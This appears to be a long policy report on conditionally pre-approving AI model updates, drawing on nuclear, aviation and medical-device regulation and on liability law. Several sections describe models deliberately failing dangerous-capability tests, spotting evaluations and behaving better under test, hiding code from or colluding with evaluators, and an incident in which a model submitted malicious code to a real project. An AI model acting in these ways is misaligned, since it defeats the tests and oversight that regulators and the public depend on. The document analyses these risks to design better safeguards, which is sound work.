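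Each forecast would need to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the general public before June 2028 without enhanced protection against biological misuse. Forecasters would predict whether, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident will have killed at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

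Developers would need authorisation for training runs and deployments above a specified level of forecast risk. The forecast is meant to trigger that requirement, but a low forecast would also act as permission, since anything below the specified level could presumably go ahead without authorisation.

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI models predict real events. It uses the Brier score, where lower is better:

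Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

The best models of 2025–26 scored significantly better than the best of 2024 (p = 0.013). They roughly matched the median member of the public but still trailed "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. The comparison with people is indirect because the people answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Abaluck linked the two periods through models that took part in both. He suggests adding regular forecasts by superforecasters until the models match them.

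A good average score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and an evaluator puts it at 0.1%. This tenfold error worsens the evaluator's expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap between two ordinary models that Abaluck uses to link the periods is 0.015, nearly 200 times as large. A regulator could therefore choose the evaluator with the best record and still get one that badly underestimates the risk of catastrophe.

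Abaluck recognises that such forecasts need several kinds of testing before anyone relies on them. Researchers would have to find out whether models with inside information beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the scores of unreleased models. They would also need to test forecasts of warning signs, such as security failures that stop short of disaster or how much one AI system can speed up the training of another, and compare all of these forecasts with those of superforecasters and betting markets on the same questions. Even models that predicted these frequent, modest events well might not predict a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened. If a high forecast leads to a pause, nobody will ever learn whether it was right.

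Abaluck also leaves the threshold at which a regulator should act to later work, though he considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly unacceptable. He suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks. Five independent dangers with a 4% chance each would then produce a headline figure of 4%, although the chance of at least one of them happening is about 18%.

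Finally, the evaluators can only forecast from what they see. Developers may hide information to avoid a shutdown, and Abaluck would punish them for this with heavy fines and criminal liability. An advanced model might also hide its own code from the evaluators or collude with them. He proposes using evaluators of different origins and not telling developers which ones, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding things.

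### Models that recognise tests

A model can also undermine an ordinary capability or safety test if it can detect the test. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or behave better than it normally would on a test of its conduct. Either would help it meet a release trigger.

Developers now treat this as a weakness in their evidence. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

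A British experiment shows how hard test results can be to interpret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its usual safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models behave better or are better at spotting a test. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

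A bigger test reduces the error due to chance, but not the error that arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the model that can do 25% of the dangerous tasks recognises half of them as a test and fails those on purpose. Its apparent success rate falls to 12.5%, and it passes the 50-task test about 96% of the time, up from 26%. The 500-task test, which caught almost every such model before, would miss this one almost every time.

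### Margins, hidden tests and combined triggers

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Lowering the limit from 10 successes to 7 would cut the chance of approving the honest 25% model to 5%, but the model that recognises half the tasks would still pass about 72% of the time. A margin helps only if the reviewer has some idea how large the error might be. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in Effective Compute between the models it tested and the danger threshold. The company dropped the figure after finding it couldn't confidently predict the size of such a buffer.

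If a test's tasks are hidden from both the developer and the model, the developer can't train the model to do well on them. But a model may still recognise an unfamiliar test by its artificial style, so the tasks also need to resemble real work. Realistic tests can be dangerous, though. In the British experiment, a model with live internet access acted on a real project. A verifier could reduce the danger by building tasks from records of how people use the model and running them on a closed copy of the internet.

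Combining triggers is the most promising reply, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. If the 25% model had to pass two independent 50-task tests, its chance of passing would fall from 26% to about 7%. The model that recognises half the tasks would still pass both about 92% of the time, because recognising tasks helps it on both tests. A second score therefore adds much less protection than a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

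Compute and time are useful here, even though they indicate little about danger by themselves, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests can't change how much compute went into training it or how much time has passed. For the coding assistant, the regulator could keep the limit on the cyberattack score, cap the extra training since January, and set the approval to expire before December. It could also send an update to full review if the assistant starts mentioning tests or behaves differently in testing than with customers. An update that met all of these conditions could still be dangerous, but only if the test scores, the training records and the customers' experience had all failed to reveal the problem.

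## Whether outsiders can still examine a release

The developer normally holds the test scores, training records and customer reports that would show whether an update is dangerous. The third premise of the case for conditional pre-approval is that an independent verifier can use this evidence to check whether a version meets its triggers. But the verifier checks only what the plan lists, so other people also need a chance to point out what the plan missed while someone can still stop the release.

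### Five requirements

Outside scrutiny depends on five things. Moving the main review from the release to the plan helps with some and makes others harder:

| Requirement | What it means | What changes when reviewers examine a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outsiders can study the model and the evidence about it | They can study the reference version, but the later versions don't exist yet |
| Timing | They have enough time before the decision | They may have months for the plan but only days for each release |
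| Independence | The developer doesn't control who examines the model or what they conclude | An outside body may approve the plan and then leave the routine checks to the developer |
| Standing to object | People with relevant evidence have a right to a hearing | After approval, they may have to show that a version misses a trigger |
| Power | An objection can change, delay or stop a release | Rejecting a plan stops every release under it, but after approval each release goes ahead by default |

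In the coding assistant example, a security researcher who reads the draft plan in January could argue for also testing whether the assistant puts hidden flaws into customers' code. The regulator could add that test before approving anything. In July, the same researcher would have at most five working days to make that argument, between the company's notice and the release, and only if the notice was public. If the July version's scores were all within the limits, the researcher would have to persuade the regulator to reopen a decision it made six months earlier.

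Failing one requirement can make the others almost useless. An evaluator with full access and no ties to the developer can't affect a launch if the report comes out a month after it.

### Fixed criteria at the Vogtle reactors

One US nuclear licensing process restricts late objections in much the same way. Under the older system, a power company needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and opponents could ask for a hearing both times. This could ruin the company. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent about $6 billion on it but never ran it commercially, largely because the state and county governments refused to take part in emergency planning.

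The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced an alternative in 1989, in rules known as 10 CFR Part 52. These allow it to issue a combined licence to build and operate a reactor before construction begins. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the acceptance criteria the finished reactor must meet. The company can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the reactor meets all the criteria.

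The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, and people the reactor could affect have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must make an initial case that the reactor does not or will not meet a particular criterion, and explain how this would make it unsafe. Someone who thinks the criterion itself is too weak must file a separate petition asking the NRC to change the licence. Even a successful petition doesn't delay fuel loading unless the NRC makes its order take effect immediately.

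If the company's report on a criterion is incomplete, one provision lets objectors argue that the missing information prevents them from making their case. A pre-approval scheme for AI would need a similar provision, because outsiders would have nothing to dispute if a developer published only the word "pass".

Vogtle units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to complete the process. They use a standard Westinghouse design, which the NRC had approved through a public rulemaking. Opponents could comment on the design then, but generally could not reopen the same questions when the NRC licensed the plant. The commissioners granted the licences in February 2012 by a vote of four to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against because he wanted the company to be bound to make safety improvements prompted by the Fukushima accident before the reactors started. The NRC ordered such improvements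 separately a month later. The NRC could still act on a new danger, but outsiders had to rely on it to do so.

Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, had to complete 398 sets of tests for unit 3. NRC staff reviewed its report on each set and inspected a sample of the work. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that some safety-related electrical cables were too close to others, and that the company had failed to identify and correct the problem. In August 2022 the NRC found that unit 3 met its criteria, and in July 2023 it found the same for unit 4. It held no hearing on whether either reactor met them. That may be because opponents had no good case, or because the standard for getting a hearing was too demanding.

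The criteria could also change after approval. Southern Nuclear obtained well over 100 amendments to unit 3's licence during construction. In 2020 it found that part of one wall stood closer to the next building than the licence allowed, and asked the NRC to reduce the required gap. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group, requested a hearing, but a licensing board refused and the NRC approved the change. The smaller gap may well have been safe. But an AI developer whose model fails a trigger will also be tempted to ask for an easier one, so outsiders need at least as much opportunity to challenge an amendment as they had with the original plan.

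The case for restricting late objections is much weaker for AI. A finished reactor that can't start earns nothing while the interest on its debts builds up, but customers can keep using the coding assistant's June version if an objection delays the July update. The nuclear timetable also wouldn't work for software, because with monthly updates and a 60-day objection period, two versions would always be waiting. The inspectors are the part of the Vogtle process most worth copying, because they worked at the site during construction and could examine something without waiting for a formal objection.

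### Delegated checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Since 2009 the FAA has allowed a unit of Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen staff.

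In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The original design let the software move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the inspector general's 2020 report, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

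The House transportation committee's 2020 report examined the Boeing employees who represented the FAA in delegated work. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

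Not every inquiry blamed delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and it cannot delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

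The FAA reviewed the MAX before it entered service, so the MAX is also an example of per-release review going wrong. For conditional pre-approval, it shows what can happen when a regulator reduces its oversight based on an early description and the product then changes. The FAA treated the MAX as a modification of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, and the international panel criticised the focus on individual changes at the expense of the whole aircraft. Comparing each AI update with a reference version carries the same danger. A PCCP relies even more on the manufacturer, because the FDA doesn't see the test results before an update is released.

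### What AI evaluators can see

Outside evaluators of AI models usually have less access than the NRC's inspectors had at Vogtle. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who get limited access to models, information they often can't verify, and days instead of weeks to do their work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

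The researchers distinguish three kinds of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's internal calculations in full and fine-tune it, which makes it easier to find abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

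Charnock and colleagues combine these with different amounts of background information to form three levels. They suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update, the middle one a significant jump in capability, and the highest a model whose release depends on the evaluation results.

Conditional pre-approval falls into the lowest category because most of the versions it covers are minor updates, and into the highest because their release depends directly on test results. The second reason matters more, because a wrong result leads to a release with no further judgement. A verifier should therefore have white-box access to the reference version and be able to demand the same access to any update that behaves oddly. The developer also has to keep the reference version available after replacing it, or nobody can repeat the original tests when a dispute arises months later.

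Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a dishonest one could misuse a version without safeguards. Developers also need staff to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures from other industries, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them.

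A long-term verifier would make such measures cheaper, since the developer could set them up once and use them for every version. The verifier would also get to know the system well, which could partly make up for having only a few days with each update. But a verifier that depends on one developer for years of income may become reluctant to fail its models.

### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

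Anthropic's Risk Reports already give outsiders one analysis that covers several models. The company says it wants outside reviewers to comment publicly on the reports, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full external review only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.
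- The public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model crosses the threshold. Its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the second condition holds. The trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can also request a review in other cases.

When a review does take place, the reviewers get good access. Each section of the report goes to at least one reviewer, and Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers can publish their disagreements and say whether they think the public redactions are justified, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The independence rules are also fairly strict. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. Neither the reviewing organisation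 nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

The policy is weaker on when outsiders review a release and what power they have. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead, and only then send the report to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, but nothing in the policy lets them block a model. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish external reviews before the board and trust consider the report, and says it may later require this.

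An earlier review also came months after the model it covered was released. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its assessment of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The report was mainly about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. METR broadly agreed with the report's conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning.

A review that comes too late to affect one model's release could still affect the next. The 30-day comment period would become a real check if Anthropic had to answer a reviewer's criticisms before releasing any further model covered by the same analysis, but the current policy doesn't require this. It requires a third party to verify about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

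### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some AI developers to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier's report would have to describe any significant limits on what it could examine. These requirements would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

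The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the department at the same time. If it decided that new information or a change to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to file an extra report. The department could also order an assessment at any time, for instance after a substantial modification. This is close to what conditional pre-approval needs, because the original judgement could still be challenged as the model changed.

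However, the July text doesn't require a developer to wait for the verifier before releasing a model. After each regular report, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give its opinion on whether that was enough. Department rules could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

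The developer would choose its own verifier, as companies do under the White House accord. The bill tries to offset this conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but to protect their licences they might also recommend every precaution they can think of.

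The public would learn less and learn it later. A developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days of receiving it. If the redactions seemed excessive, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the department to review them. Researchers and customers could not request a review, and documents the department received would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

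Some of these details may change. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

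The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. The revised version would let stronger state laws stand, which would protect the annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028. These audits check compliance, so they can reveal that a developer has skipped a test it promised to run. But they are too infrequent to serve as a check on each release. Anthropic had six launches in 2025, and an auditor who came once a year could have arrived after all of them.

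California has no comparable audit requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. It supports this approach but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Conditional pre-approval would need that capacity from the start, because permission to release would depend on the checks.

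### The same test for per-release review

Reviewing each release doesn't guarantee outside scrutiny either. The White House framework for 30-day government reviews, for example, is secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and sets out what the public should be able to find out about it:

| Question | What De Mooy asks for |
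|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | The kinds of capability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence and an explanation of how the NSA's director decides |
| How long can it last? | A maximum period, written reasons for the outcome, and release by default if time runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for choosing organisations |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | A written explanation, a way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority |
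| What will the public learn? | Yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction |

The executive order leaves most of these questions open. It sets the 30-day limit, but De Mooy points out that it doesn't define when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when the period ends. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but no criteria for choosing them had been published. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, also found no such criteria in the order.

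Government testers can examine a nearly finished model before its launch. The government can also affect releases. Its order in June kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days, according to De Mooy. But researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups can't take part, and a developer that disagrees has no defined right of appeal. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the tests were weak or because officials wanted it released.

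Developers' own reviews are more open, since a system card describes many of the tests. But developers usually publish the card on launch day, so outsiders have no time to respond before the decision to release.

De Mooy's call for release by default is compatible with the rule that an unfinished test under a pre-approval must count as a failure. In the White House process, officials can delay a model without giving a reason, and a deadline would force them to name a legal power to keep delaying it. Under conditional pre-approval, by contrast, the developer has already been excused from a full review on the understanding that the agreed tests will take place, so it is reasonable to make the developer wait until they do.

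### Publishing the plan for comment

A public plan could allow more scrutiny than a secret review in the last month before a launch. People outside the government would have months to study the proposed tests, and one good objection could improve every release under the plan. They could also compare plans and ask why one company's limit was looser than another's.

When US agencies make general rules, they publish a draft and invite comments. They must respond to the significant comments, or a court may overturn the rule. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would apply this procedure to the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and to the definition of a substantial modification. But permission for one company's model would probably count as a licence rather than a general rule, so a pre-approval scheme would need its own requirement for public comment.

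Some parts of a plan must stay secret. If a developer knew the exact test tasks, for example, it could train its model to perform well on them. De Mooy notes that under export controls, the US government published the technical thresholds for encryption and computing hardware for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified. The coding assistant's plan could likewise state the permitted score, the kinds of attack covered and the effort testers must make, while keeping the tasks hidden. Medical-device regulation discloses less than this, since the public sees only a summary of each PCCP.

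People can't comment on a danger that nobody has noticed, however well a plan is publicised. No one commenting on a plan for GPT-4o updates could have examined the version that became sycophantic, because it didn't exist yet. Outsiders therefore need a second chance to object, when the developer gives notice of a release. The developer would publish the version's scores, and anyone could submit evidence of a serious danger, whether or not the version met its triggers. To prevent objections made only to cause delay, the regulator could require objectors to submit a result that the verifier can reproduce within a few days, and hold the release until the verifier has tried.

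The academic in the coding assistant example, who doubled the January version's cyberattack score with a cheap add-on, would meet that standard. Under rules like those at Vogtle, the academic could have used the same evidence only to petition for a change to the approval, because the June update had met every trigger. The company could have released the update while the regulator considered the petition.

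## Who answers when an approved release does harm

Some dangers will draw no objections because nobody notices them before the release. Suppose the coding assistant's May update scores 33 on the cyberattack test, and testers get past its refusals in 1.5% of attempts. It meets both triggers, so the company releases it. But the update has also made the assistant more likely to leave gaps in login checks, which neither trigger measures. A hospital uses the new version to write code for its pharmacy system. Criminals get in through a gap and lock the system, and a patient dies because a drug arrives too late.

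The fourth premise of the case for conditional pre-approval is that an identifiable party remains responsible for a release like this one. The company, the laboratory that verified the scores and the regulator all did what the plan required. Whether the patient's family can still hold any of them responsible depends on how much legal protection the approval gives.

### Whether approval protects the developer

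In most American product cases, following a safety regulation helps the defendant but doesn't decide the case. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, courts should consider compliance but may still find the product defective. The family could argue that any careful company would have checked the assistant's code for common security flaws, even if the plan didn't require it. The company would reply that an expert regulator had studied the tests and found them sufficient.

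Makers of some medical devices get much stronger protection. Federal law stops states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, a rule called pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this rule also blocks most state-law claims for damages over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

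The court had reached the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA had found the part equivalent to an older device but had not judged whether it was safe. 510(k) reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

Most AI medical devices go through 510(k) clearance, which generally doesn't block state-law injury claims, so a manufacturer that follows its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can still be sued. It is less clear whether a patient can sue over a change made under the plan for a device with premarket approval, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question. The manufacturer could argue that the FDA approved the plan, so a jury cannot require different tests. The patient could answer that the FDA never saw the test results for the version that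 caused the harm.

No federal law gives frontier models this kind of protection. Congress would have to decide whether to add it to a pre-approval scheme, and the hospital case is a reason to hesitate. If an engineer had noticed the missing login checks in early May, the threat of a lawsuit would have given the company a good reason to fix them before releasing the update. Full protection would have removed that threat, because the update met every trigger. Several states offer partial protection for FDA-approved drugs, where compliance protects the manufacturer from punitive damages but patients can still claim compensation.

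The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it gives less weight to approval. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. That wouldn't help the coding company, because no law required the assistant to write insecure code.

### Proposals to make developers pay

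According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill's sponsors presented it in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

If that means liability without proof of carelessness, meeting the triggers would be no defence. The clearest case would be an agent that breaks into a hospital's network on its own while doing some other task. The pharmacy case is less clear, because the assistant only wrote the code and the hospital chose to run it. A criminal's use of a model for an attack might fall outside the clause, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

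The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, takes a different approach to these gaps. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. To prove a design defect, the family would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. That should be easy if the April version wrote sound login checks. The hospital could also be liable if it had substantially modified the assistant without permission or deliberately misused it.

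A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would introduce strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's losses. The institute's companion bill on product liability would let victims sue the developer, distributor and deployer together, with the cost divided according to how much each contributed to the harm. Under that bill, rigorous testing before release would be one factor in judging whether a model was defective. It seems sensible to treat a pre-approval's triggers the same way, so that the developer could use its test results as evidence but a court could still ask what the tests had missed.

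### The verifier and the regulator

In the United States, a company that carries out safety checks for someone else is sometimes liable to the people those checks are meant to protect. But the family would have to show that the laboratory was careless, and the laboratory measured both triggers correctly.

A European case shows that a verifier may have little liability when a product does harm. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German body that assessed PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. A patient sued TÜV, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, although it must act on evidence that a device may not comply. The German courts then rejected her claim.

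The laboratory would likewise bear more responsibility if one of its testers had noticed the missing login checks and said nothing. A pre-approval could make the duty to speak up explicit by requiring the verifier to report anything alarming, whether or not it relates to a trigger.

The regulator would be the hardest to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims against the US government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that exception to claims over a fire on a Boeing 707, which the FAA had certified under a system of spot checks. A regulator's choice of which dangers a plan should test for would probably fall under the same exception.

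The exception doesn't cover officials who ignore a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving the test data the law required. If the law required the regulator to receive the laboratory's results before each release, and the regulator allowed an update without them, the family might have a similar claim. Precise duties can therefore make a regulator more accountable and the process more predictable for the developer.

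The developer is still the best party to hold responsible for the release itself. It chose the training data, knows the most about the update, and could have held the update back even after it met every trigger. A scheme could require a named executive to sign each release and the company to accept that meeting the triggers is no defence against a compensation claim. The laboratory would then answer for careless or dishonest tests, and the regulator would have to explain publicly why it thought the triggers were enough.

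### When the developer can rewrite the conditions

This assumes that everyone knows which conditions applied on the day of the release, which is less certain when they are in a developer's own safety policy. In *Silent Revision*, a study from September 2026, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute examined the safety policies of all twelve developers that published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Seven had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and asked whether readers would learn what had changed from the developer's own account of each revision.

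The study counts a change as material if it alters, for example, a threshold, who must act or how binding a promise is. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of what it had changed. These contained 392 material changes. The accounts didn't mention 118 of them at all. For another 134, they named the general subject without making clear what had changed or in which direction. This produces a strict and a lenient measure:

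strict: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64% of changes not fully identified

lenient: 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30% of changes not identified at all

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. The policies didn't necessarily become weaker overall, because developers also added 173 new commitments, which the percentage leaves out. But developers were more open about improvements. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of the weakened or removed commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones in their accounts of the changes.

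Google DeepMind's policy originally described one threshold as a substantial speedup in AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic did better with five of its seven revisions, publishing copies of the policy with every edit marked. It didn't publish a marked copy for its largest revision, version 3.0, which made 86 material changes. Its account of that revision didn't mention 27 of them, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

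Zhu used Anthropic's Claude for the first round of classifying the changes and Claude models for all the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the material independently. The models' classifications often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. On a sample of 50 changes, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in the study's own coding. Both also classified most changes as weakenings, so the broad pattern held, but independent human coders might have read the policies differently.

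The study doesn't show that developers meant to hide anything, and anyone with the old versions could compare the policies line by line. But Anthropic's separate compliance framework had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company withdrew the first three from the site that hosts the framework. If a release in January 2026 had caused harm, an outsider could no longer use that site to check which promises applied at the time.

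A developer shouldn't be able to change a pre-approval's triggers on its own. The regulator could keep the official copy and every earlier version, and treat any change to a trigger as a new application. California and the EU's Code of Practice already require developers to explain revisions to their safety policies, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu proposes a list that also states the direction of each change. A redline comparing the old and new versions could easily produce most of it.

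### Expiry and incident reports

Expiry is the simplest way to end an approval, because nobody has to prove anything went wrong. After the coding assistant's approval expires, customers can keep using the December version unless the approval's terms forbid it.

An American regulator would have to draft the expiry rule carefully, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a licence for a continuing activity generally doesn't expire until the agency has decided on a renewal application filed in time. A company could therefore keep releasing updates under old triggers while an understaffed regulator worked through its application. Congress could prevent this by stating that a pre-approval always ends on its expiry date.

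Withdrawing an approval early depends on learning about harm. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

The hospital death would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California. The state's definition covers stolen model weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A pre-approval needs a much lower reporting threshold. One death may not justify taking the assistant away from every customer, but it is a good reason to examine the June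 update before release.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House, would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down the system. Companies that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it might therefore not cover the breach that preceded it by days, in which an agent built on OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

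### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two models offline without publishing its grounds. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

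Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The government's reason became public mainly through David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports his account that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. IAPP quotes a senior White House official who called the order a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

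Anthropic thought the danger was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon researchers had used the method to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Haiku 4.5.

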